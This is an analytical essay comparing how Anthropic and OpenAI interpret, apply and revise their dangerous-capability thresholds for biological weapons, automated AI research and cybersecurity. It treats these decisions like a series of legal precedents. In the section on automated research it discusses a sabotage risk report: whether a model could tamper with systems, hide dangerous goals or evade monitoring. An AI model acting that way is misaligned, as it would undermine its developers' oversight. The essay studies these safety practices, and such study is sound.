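On the first long virology task, which was automated, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 benchmark that Mythos Preview had narrowly passed. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards, and did not change its conclusion about CB-1. The benchmarks therefore help show whether a model has crossed the threshold but do not define it.

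Besides the model's strong results with experts, Anthropic relied on a comparison with its own past decisions. Mythos 5 outperformed "previous models for which we did not rule out CB-1", so the company would classify it as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This *a fortiori* reasoning is the clearest example in the series of one decision relying on earlier ones. However, only the burden of proof carried over, because the earlier decisions gave no interpretation of "significantly help" for Anthropic to follow.

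Anthropic probably never settled the question about Opus 4. A year after committing to keep evaluating that model, it still described earlier models as ones it had not ruled out.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic likewise acts as though its models have crossed CB-1. It was firmer on 1 September, in the summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It explained this as meaning that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. If that were an official reading, it would lower the threshold, which also requires help with deploying the weapon. However, a one-line explanation in a summary is close to a passing remark, and Anthropic does not say in the summary what had changed since June.

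The choice of verb made little difference. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models at CB-1. This leaves few cases in which it could use the right to remove them, which it had reserved for Opus 4.

### The "very literal reading" of CB-2

Anthropic's policy in April 2026 defined a model as having CB-2 capabilities if it could "significantly help" threat actors make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It gave a moderately resourced team with expert backing as an example of such actors. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below this threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones.

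The tests supported that conclusion. Anthropic's benchmark for CB-2 required at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, to give the model the top score of 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave it a 4. Ten biologists with PhDs also had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and the graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. On a test of RNA sequence design, the model's average score was above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists but below the best specialist's score.

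Anthropic conceded that "under a very literal reading of the current language" of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant actors by making them more productive in general. It rejected this reading because it "does not map on to the safety risks" the policy addresses. Anthropic instead takes the threshold to mean "a major step-change in what threat actors become capable of", such as the one that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. It said it would probably revise the text to match this interpretation.

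Anthropic's first supporting argument was that CB-2 has to be harder to reach than CB-1 and "would be meaningless if it were synonymous with CB-1". Judges argue similarly when they reject an interpretation that would leave part of a statute without effect. The second was that Anthropic's tests resembled an older definition in its policy, which required a model to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

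This passage is the closest in the series to a judicial ruling because Anthropic described the reading it was rejecting, decided the question and gave a reason that someone else could apply to another model. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on such analyses, so the interpretation Anthropic adopted also had more authority than a remark by technical staff. The decision passes the first two of the four tests, which none of the 2025 decisions on known weapons did.

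It is less clear whether the text allowed it. *Kisor* reserves deference for ambiguous rules, so Anthropic's concession about the literal meaning would count against the company. But courts also consider a rule's purpose and structure when deciding what it means.

A footnote in the 2025 policy said that where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the text in the next update. Version 3.4 no longer contains the footnote, but Anthropic roughly followed this procedure. It published its reading on 7 April, did not change CB-2 in the 29 April update, and reworded it in version 3.3 on 26 May.

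### The new wording and the first close decision

Under the revised threshold, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The revised threshold does not use the phrase "significantly help".

| | May 2025 (then called CBRN-4) | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
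| What the model must do | Substantially raise their abilities, for example through new designs or much faster work | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Replace scarce experts, so that the team can complete the whole process from design to deployment |
| Scale of harm | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The lower scale of harm makes the threshold easier to reach, but requiring the model to replace experts throughout the process makes it harder. The change from help to replacement matters more for recent models, because Anthropic had already conceded that these models help.

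The only reason Anthropic gave for the revision on its policy page was to "better track the threat model of concern". It had presented the edits in version 3.1 as clarifications, but did not use that word on the page for this revision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' published terms, Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

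The Mythos 5 card appeared two weeks after the revision. The best evidence that this model had crossed CB-2 came from a beneficial exercise, planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and all six pairs had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

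Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, since non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if specialist knowledge made no difference, and much less often if specialists kept a clear lead. But the exercise had three pairs on each side and no group working without the model, so it cannot show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

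In a test of scientific judgement, models had to predict which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Several earlier Claude models did worse when given potentially misleading training data, while Mythos 5's performance stayed steady. Expert testers also described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

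Anthropic weighed this against the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement. Mythos 5 mostly recombined published knowledge, overcomplicated its designs and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed. Five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. The company also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, because in its experience AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

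Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2 but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", but not in most. Its decision implies that replacement in a few areas is not enough under the new text, but it did not say how many areas would be enough.

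Anthropic then acted in part as if the model had crossed the threshold. Its plan for CB-2 is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to a wider set of uses, and it released Fable 5 with new filters that restrict frontier biology research and pass such requests to a less capable model. It conceded that a determined attempt by a sophisticated and well-resourced state could still have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the model.

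In its June decisions, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 or CB-2, and it treated the model as over the first threshold and below the second. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to act as though the model had crossed both, because a model near a threshold could not count as sufficiently far below it. For Mythos 5, the burden of proof that Anthropic dropped in February may have mattered more than the wording it changed in May.

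In September Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It described the threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", so it has kept the new reading for at least one more model.

### Honest clarification or a rule moved to fit?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company announced its reading of CB-2, and its likely revision of the text, seven weeks before it changed anything. It was then assessing a model that it had already decided not to release generally, for reasons unrelated to the policy, so no public launch depended on the outcome. The old text also could not be used to identify which models needed extra protection, because many existing models would have crossed the threshold if a general gain in productivity were enough.

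Anthropic's reasons also stayed much the same after the rewording. Weak open-ended thinking and poor strategic judgement kept Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April and Mythos 5 below it in June. Mythos 5 also appears to miss the benchmark that the company had published before the revision, which required at least three experts to give the top score. In June only two biology experts rated the model at or above the level of a knowledgeable specialist, which is one step below the top. The chemistry experts were more impressed, but only occasionally thought it approached world-leading expertise.

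A critic would first point out that both thresholds contained the words "significantly help" in April. Anthropic cites a model's ability to save experts substantial time as a reason for stronger safeguards under CB-1, but it dismissed a similar benefit as general productivity under CB-2, where the people getting help have experts working with them.

The critic could then quote Anthropic's June statement that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That is much more than a general gain in productivity. Leaving aside the scale of harm, these statements come close to a finding that the model met the April wording, and Anthropic published them two weeks after that wording had lapsed.

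The older definition also supports the critic's argument. In April Anthropic quoted the sentence about lifting PhD biologists to the level of a state-backed team, but the 2025 threshold also listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way for a model to reach it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably provide this acceleration, but under the new text acceleration is not enough by itself.

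On the published evidence, the April reading was probably sincere, and Mythos 5 probably fell short of it. A company looking for a loophole would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the literal reading. But the new wording is harder to meet than the April reading. It requires that a team could complete the whole process, and a team with continuous access to a world-leading expert could still fail. Anthropic may also have seen early results from Mythos 5 before it settled that wording.

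Amending the text in public is a legitimate way to change a rule, and Anthropic announced the problem first, which is more than the *Fox* standard's ban on silent departures would require. But in the June card it quoted the new threshold without the old one and did not say whether Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 as worded in April. Outsiders therefore know that the rule changed and roughly why, but not whether the change determined the outcome.

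## Successive decisions: Anthropic on automated AI research

Anthropic changed the text of its threshold for automated AI research even more often than that of CB-2. It rewrote the threshold in February 2026 and revised it in April and July, publishing findings under each version. The threshold is meant to address a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic worries that progress could then outpace its methods of assessing and reducing risk.

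### Two levels of automation

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set two levels for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Effective scaling counts better methods as extra computing power, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given result counts as a doubling. Anthropic estimated that from early 2018 to early 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run a factor of 3. Together these come to about 35-fold growth a year. AI R&D-5 required two years of such growth in one, which is 35 × 35, a figure Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000-fold.

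AI R&D-4 compares a model with a person, while AI R&D-5 measures how fast the world's best models are improving. A company could automate all its junior research jobs and still see little acceleration, for example because it has too few chips to run the extra experiments.

AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to have its ASL-3 security in place. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the model.

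### Ruling out the entry-level researcher

In November 2025, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross AI R&D-4. The model's scores were just high enough that Anthropic could not rule the threshold out from tests alone, so it also relied on its interpretation of the threshold. It interpreted full automation as requiring "robust, long-horizon competence", not just the ability to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks. Opus 4.5 would struggle to stay on course for several weeks, investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher could.

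Suppose a junior researcher's year consists of a hundred tasks of less than a day each and two six-week projects. On Anthropic's reading, a model that completes 95 of the short tasks but loses track of both projects is below the threshold, however quickly it does the short ones.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests were no longer useful for ruling the threshold out. On a test of speeding up low-level code, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. But Opus 4.6 passed only 66% of the harder tests for a new compiler, against a pass mark of 90%, and it narrowly missed the pass mark on a set of software problems that Anthropic uses for a less demanding checkpoint.

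Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross AI R&D-4, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone".

The reasoning about Opus 4.6 is good evidence that Anthropic carried over its earlier interpretation of AI R&D-4. Anthropic restated its interpretation of full automation in almost the same words, and referred back to its explanation for Opus 4.5 when listing the skills the new model lacked. The interpretation is also general enough to apply to other models. By contrast, Anthropic's June decision on CB-1, which concerns biological weapons, carried over only a burden of proof. However, Anthropic used its interpretation of AI R&D-4 for just three months before removing that threshold from its policy.

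### A promise to write the report anyway

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it. Each report would meet the standard for the affirmative case at AI R&D-4, whether or not Anthropic found that the model had crossed that threshold. This would keep the company in compliance "without making difficult calls about edge cases". Anthropic gave much the same reason on its policy page in February, writing that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

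Anthropic kept the promise on 10 February 2026 by publishing its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. It reported that tests had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also described the monitoring and security that would make harmful plans hard to carry out. It judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible".

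Anthropic explained this caution by comparing it with its May 2025 decision to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. That decision had done little to interpret the threshold it concerned, but it served as a model for handling doubt about a different one. The cases differ in that Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but did decide that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, while admitting it was uncertain.

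The promise was good for safety, since a mistaken judgment about the threshold would no longer leave a model without a safety argument. It also made the interpretation of the threshold matter less. Once Anthropic had ASL-3 security and was going to write the report anyway, a finding that a model had crossed AI R&D-4 would have changed very little. Anthropic expected this and wrote that its evaluations for this threshold would no longer be "load-bearing".

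Two weeks after the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy the promise referred to. The current policy contains a related duty to publish a risk analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. This duty is more secure than a promise in a system card, because Anthropic has to record any change to it. But the duty is to analyse the risks, whereas the affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had made them acceptable.

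### Old and new thresholds with similar names

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one threshold for sabotage and another for automated research, but none for entry-level research. A system reaches the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, so that it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic later renamed this the threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. In the Mythos Preview card, it described the threshold as similar in spirit to the old one for entry-level research.

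The new automated research threshold is closer to AI R&D-5. It covers systems that could take over the work of large, leading research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields where rapid advances could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research.

The February finding on Opus 4.6 and the April finding on Mythos Preview therefore concern different thresholds for automated research. In February Anthropic decided that the model could not do a junior researcher's whole job. In April it was deciding whether AI could replace its entire research staff or had dramatically accelerated the field. A model could take over every junior job at the company and still fall short of the new threshold. If Anthropic later announces that a model has reached that threshold, the previous model may already have been able to do a junior researcher's job.

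If Anthropic had a model that met the new threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It has committed to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

All the new wordings involve doubling the speed of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. Because progress multiplies from year to year, doubling its rate squares the yearly factor. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for 9-fold progress overall. At double the rate, a year would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

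Anthropic adds in the footnote that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Its own figures can be used to show why. If AI tools make researchers twice as productive, and two years of algorithmic improvement therefore arrive in one, algorithms become 9 times as efficient instead of 3. Computing power still only triples, because better research tools do not add chip-making capacity. Total progress is 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold progress with the same growth in computing power, researchers would need to improve algorithms 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

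The choice of baseline matters just as much. The 9-fold figure is an illustration, and Anthropic's 2025 estimate for the years up to 2024 was 35-fold. If 35-fold progress is normal, an 81-fold year would be only about a quarter faster.

### Three versions of the rule

In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if Anthropic determined that it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this language was unclear. It could refer to the progress of AI capabilities as a whole or to a doubling of researchers' productivity.

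In the February staff survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100%, with estimates ranging from 30% to 700%. People are often poor judges of their own productivity. But if doubled productivity had been enough to reach the threshold, Anthropic would have had some evidence that a model already on sale had reached it.

In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic chose aggregate progress. It also set out two separate ways to reach the threshold. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $100 million a year, for instance, models that could do all their work for $500 million a year would count.

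The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that if the trend continued it "could lead to even greater acceleration".

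Anthropic's policy page called this a clearer definition that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the company acknowledged in the changelog that the revision "involves some substantive changes" to fit its underlying intent. The older text supports Anthropic's account of what it meant by progress, since AI R&D-5 had measured the growth of effective computing power and never mentioned productivity. However, the comparison with a world without AI contributions was new, as Version 3.0 had compared progress with what actually happened between 2018 and 2024.

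That new comparison raised the question of whether to count cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic excluded them in version 3.4, dated 8 July, reasoning that if the two effects continued to cancel out, progress could well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The rate of progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

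Three hypothetical years show how much the wording matters. They use the footnote's figures and assume that 9-fold progress was both the average from 2018 to 2024 and the fastest rate ever sustained without much help from AI. AI could not replace the entire research staff in any of them.

In the first year, AI tools double researchers' productivity, and progress is 27-fold instead of 9-fold, as in the calculation above. In the second year, chips are scarce and the easy ideas have run out. Humans alone would have made only 3-fold progress, but AI does enough of the research to keep it at 9-fold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has exactly doubled the rate. In the third year, companies spend so much on chips that computing power grows 27-fold and total progress is 81-fold, with little contribution from AI.

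| Has AI research reached the threshold? | AI R&D-5 (2025) | 3.0, read as productivity | 3.0, read as aggregate progress | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools: 27-fold instead of 9-fold | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Offset slowdown: 9-fold instead of 3-fold | No | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Chip boom: 81-fold with little help from AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The chip boom meets the 2025 test because the numerical part of AI R&D-5 counted growth from any source, although the phrase "ability to cause" suggests that Anthropic meant growth caused by AI. If AI-driven research had produced the 81-fold year, it would have met every version of the test, though it would have met version 3.4 only if further acceleration seemed likely.

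In the offset slowdown case, the year does not meet the threshold in version 3.0 as Anthropic says it meant it, because one year of progress took one year. The year probably meets the threshold in version 3.1, but not in version 3.4. By restoring a comparison with the past, Anthropic undid an apparently unintended effect of its April wording. This makes it harder to see the July revision as simply loosening the rule, even though it excludes cases that the April text probably covered.

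A reasonable objection to it remains. In the offset slowdown, AI does so much of the research that progress depends on it, and its developers may find that research harder to check. Anthropic would probably answer that its threshold for misaligned AI systems covers this danger, and that the automated research threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. That division is fair, but for misaligned systems Anthropic plans only to report on capabilities, monitoring and risk. Its much more demanding plans for security and record-keeping fall under the automated research threshold.

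Anthropic made another change in July that it did not mention in the changelog. In April the requirement was a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration, and since July it has been a trend that "seems likely to lead" to it. The new wording applies to every claim of dramatic acceleration, not just to unusual ones like the offset slowdown. A developer can often show that a feedback loop is possible but may not be able to show that one is likely until the loop has begun.

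### Why the threshold is hard to measure

Anthropic has openly acknowledged the difficulty, which stems from the policy's wording. The company can't observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. The comparison with its fastest past rate of progress is easier to check, but someone still has to decide when AI contributions became significant, ending the baseline period. The policy also doesn't name an index or test for "aggregate capabilities".

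Unlike the weapons thresholds, this one also depends on more than what a model can do. If the same model were in use during the offset slowdown and in a later year when chips were plentiful again, progress might be fast enough to meet the threshold only in the later year. A stronger model could also fall short when chips were scarce, even after a weaker one had met the threshold when they were plentiful. The *a fortiori* reasoning that Anthropic used for CB-1 is therefore much less reliable here. An earlier finding can guide a later one only if Anthropic also explains what it assumed about the other drivers of progress.

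### The findings since February 2026

The first Risk Report under version 3.0 relied on the test that the new policy had just dropped. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. It therefore concluded that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

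This argument works for full automation, because a model that can't replace junior researchers can't replace the whole research staff. It is weaker for acceleration, since a tool can make researchers faster without replacing any of them. The old interpretation was still used after its threshold was replaced, but only as evidence that partly answered a new question.

On 7 April, five days after version 3.1 took effect, Anthropic published its finding on Claude Mythos Preview. Capabilities had been improving faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-driven research. It did not find that the model had reached the threshold.

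The causes of the gains were decisive because of how Anthropic had written the rule. If AI contributed little, progress would have been almost as fast without it, and the model fails the first condition for dramatic acceleration as well as the second. Under the numerical test in AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have had to ask only whether the gains were large enough, not what caused them.

Anthropic must have been well into assessing Mythos Preview when it issued version 3.1, so a sceptic may wonder whether it fitted the rule to the model. But version 3.0 already asked what "a model could" do, and it is hard to read those words as covering gains that came mainly from elsewhere. A more serious problem is that outsiders can do little to check the attribution, because only Anthropic knows which ideas went into the model and whether people or AI came up with them.

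Later decisions can cite the finding on Mythos Preview to support the general point that an upward bend in the trend is not enough by itself, but the finding provides no method for dividing credit between people and AI. Dividing credit will become harder as staff use AI at every stage of their work. For example, an engineer who asks Claude for ten ideas and develops one could fairly attribute the result to either Claude or themselves.

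Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before it published its second Risk Report on 14 August, and the report had to cover both along with the company's other public models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

Anthropic found that its models did not meet the automated research threshold. According to an article carried by the trading platform Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, and AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster. But Anthropic did not yet believe that the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk as low.

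The company also lowered its confidence in this judgement, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, likewise describes a rating that stayed at "low" with noticeably less conviction. Such admissions count against the worry that published reasons discourage candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he had been sceptical of these periodic reports but changed his mind. He credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose.

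Anthropic gave different reasons for its April and August findings. In April, it based its finding on Mythos Preview on what had caused the gains. In August, it accepted that AI was speeding up its research and based its finding on the size of the effect. The two reasons are compatible because the rule requires both a large acceleration and the right cause, but a model could meet one requirement and not the other. Predicting the next finding would require knowing how Anthropic applies both.

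Anthropic made the August finding five weeks after revising the threshold, which invites the same suspicion as the rewording of CB-2 two weeks before the Mythos 5 decision. The published reason largely removes that suspicion, because Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, which is close to the comparison in the April text. Under the policy's arithmetic, research that is less than twice as fast should produce less than double the rate of progress. The models would also have fallen short under version 3.1, so the July revision does not appear to have changed the outcome.

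Anthropic won't be able to use the same argument if its research does become twice as fast. As the 27-fold year shows, doubled research speed would not prove that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic would have to estimate the effect on aggregate progress, compare it with the fastest rate in its past and decide whether further acceleration "seems likely". Its published findings up to August give little guidance on any of these steps.

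## Successive decisions: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reworded its thresholds so often that a new finding could reflect a new model, a different interpretation of the threshold, or a change to the threshold itself. OpenAI's record is easier to interpret because it made its main threshold decisions between July 2025 and September 2026 under the same version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Amendments therefore cannot explain any change in its conclusions.

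### High without "definitive evidence"

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

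OpenAI called that phrase its "defined threshold", but it is a paraphrase that leaves out a comparison. The framework's test is whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone who relied on the paraphrase might instead compare ChatGPT Agent with other chatbots of 2025, which would make its help look much smaller.

The test results did not point clearly in either direction.

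| Test | ChatGPT Agent and earlier models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40%, as was the much older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on fixing errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | All the models fell in the same range | Above 63%, the level of a strong PhD expert, but not above the experts' consensus answers at 80% |
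| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3, a model from April 2025 | No expert score given |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the last test. Its staff found ChatGPT Agent about as good as o3 except on tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources, where they saw some new abilities that would be useful to an attacker. Two SecureBio virologists also found it easier than with earlier models to combine background research, experimental design and practical advice in one request.

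OpenAI asked seven other biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from related fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

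Whether that amounts to High depends partly on who counts as a novice. The framework defines one as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and a graduate student with laboratory experience has more than that. The experts' findings are strong evidence for High if such a student still counts, but the case is much weaker if only the undergraduate does. OpenAI could have settled this when it explained the decision, and anyone assessing a later model could then have used its answer.

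OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. Suppose High means 30 successes in the hypothetical trial with a hundred graduates, and successive models reach 24, 26, 28 and 30. A developer that only asks whether each model is much better than the last will not notice that one has reached the threshold. OpenAI's reasoning avoids this mistake and would apply to any model. It justifies caution near the threshold but does not help anyone work out where the threshold is.

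### What separated ChatGPT Agent from o3

OpenAI had placed o3 below High only three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the safety blog ailabwatch, pointed out that o3 and ChatGPT Agent performed similarly on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. The post agreed that ChatGPT Agent might be High but said o3 might be too, since it had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The post also said OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not give novices meaningful help.

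The most convincing difference between ChatGPT Agent and o3 is the ability to search. Better access to obscure publications makes a model more useful to an attacker, so this difference meets Lamond's condition that a distinction must bear on the outcome. But o3 could also browse, and OpenAI compared the two systems with browsing enabled in several tests, so the distinction would have to be that ChatGPT Agent searches better and can act on what it finds. SecureBio's results support that, although its staff could test only small samples by hand.

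If accumulated progress justified caution in July, as OpenAI argued, it probably justified some in April too, because o3 was also a small step beyond a model near the threshold. One fair defense is that caution has to start somewhere and that any starting point between two similar models will look arbitrary. This defense implies that OpenAI changed how it handled doubt without finding a new fact about the model.

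The framework also contains a small rule of precedent in a footnote. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has found below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI described ChatGPT Agent as in the same family as o3 and its gain in biology as "incremental". If the footnote covered ChatGPT Agent, the finding on o3 would have been a reason to treat it as below High too. OpenAI took the more careful course of treating it as High, and did not say that it had to distinguish or revise the earlier finding.

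### How the precaution became a default

In August 2025 OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, in almost the same words and again without definitive evidence. Its position had hardly changed more than a year later, when it concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. It added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might still change this conclusion.

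At the start of the same chapter, however, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology. The two statements differ in the same way as Anthropic's descriptions of CB-1, which went from "hard to be confident" in April 2026 to "we judge" in September. This may only be loose drafting, but it shows how a precaution can come to look like a finding after enough repetition, without anyone having decided the question in between.

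The reasoning behind the designation did become more specific. For each of four tests related to the High threshold, OpenAI set an indicative score based on expert performance. Reaching that score suggests that a model may have crossed the threshold.

| Test | Indicative score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
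| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may have more knowledge than its answers show. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and would have passed two without it. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests may no longer distinguish between strong models and is considering retiring them, which would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed. OpenAI does not say in the card how many passes would justify treating a model as High.

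Before assessing Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns new threats. In the new set, models make predictions about viruses and proteins from laboratory data, most of it unpublished. Astra stayed below the indicative score on all four tests. OpenAI called most of the indicative scores preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

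A developer could effectively raise a threshold without changing its wording by replacing an easy test with a harder one. OpenAI ruled this out for Astra by also publishing the model's results on the two retired tests. Astra scored 0% on one, against a warning level of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a warning level of 90%, so the new tests did not change the outcome. Anthropic published no such comparison when it assessed Mythos 5 under the reworded CB-2.

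### Cybersecurity: High as a planning assumption

ChatGPT Agent was far from the High threshold in cybersecurity. In one simulated attack on a small online shop's network, neither it nor OpenAI's other models could reach the target, even with hints. They succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

The framework describes a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach this level. Like the decision on ChatGPT Agent, this decision shifted the burden of proof before any model had clearly crossed the threshold, but it covered models that did not yet exist.

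In that announcement OpenAI also described a High model as one that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or help substantially with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first of these abilities closely resembles OpenAI's September 2026 description of a Critical model as one that can discover and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human direction. If both descriptions are official readings, High and Critical differ mainly in the word "many" and in how little human help the model needs. However, neither description replaces the framework's text, and the December one appeared in a statement of plans rather than a decision about a particular model.

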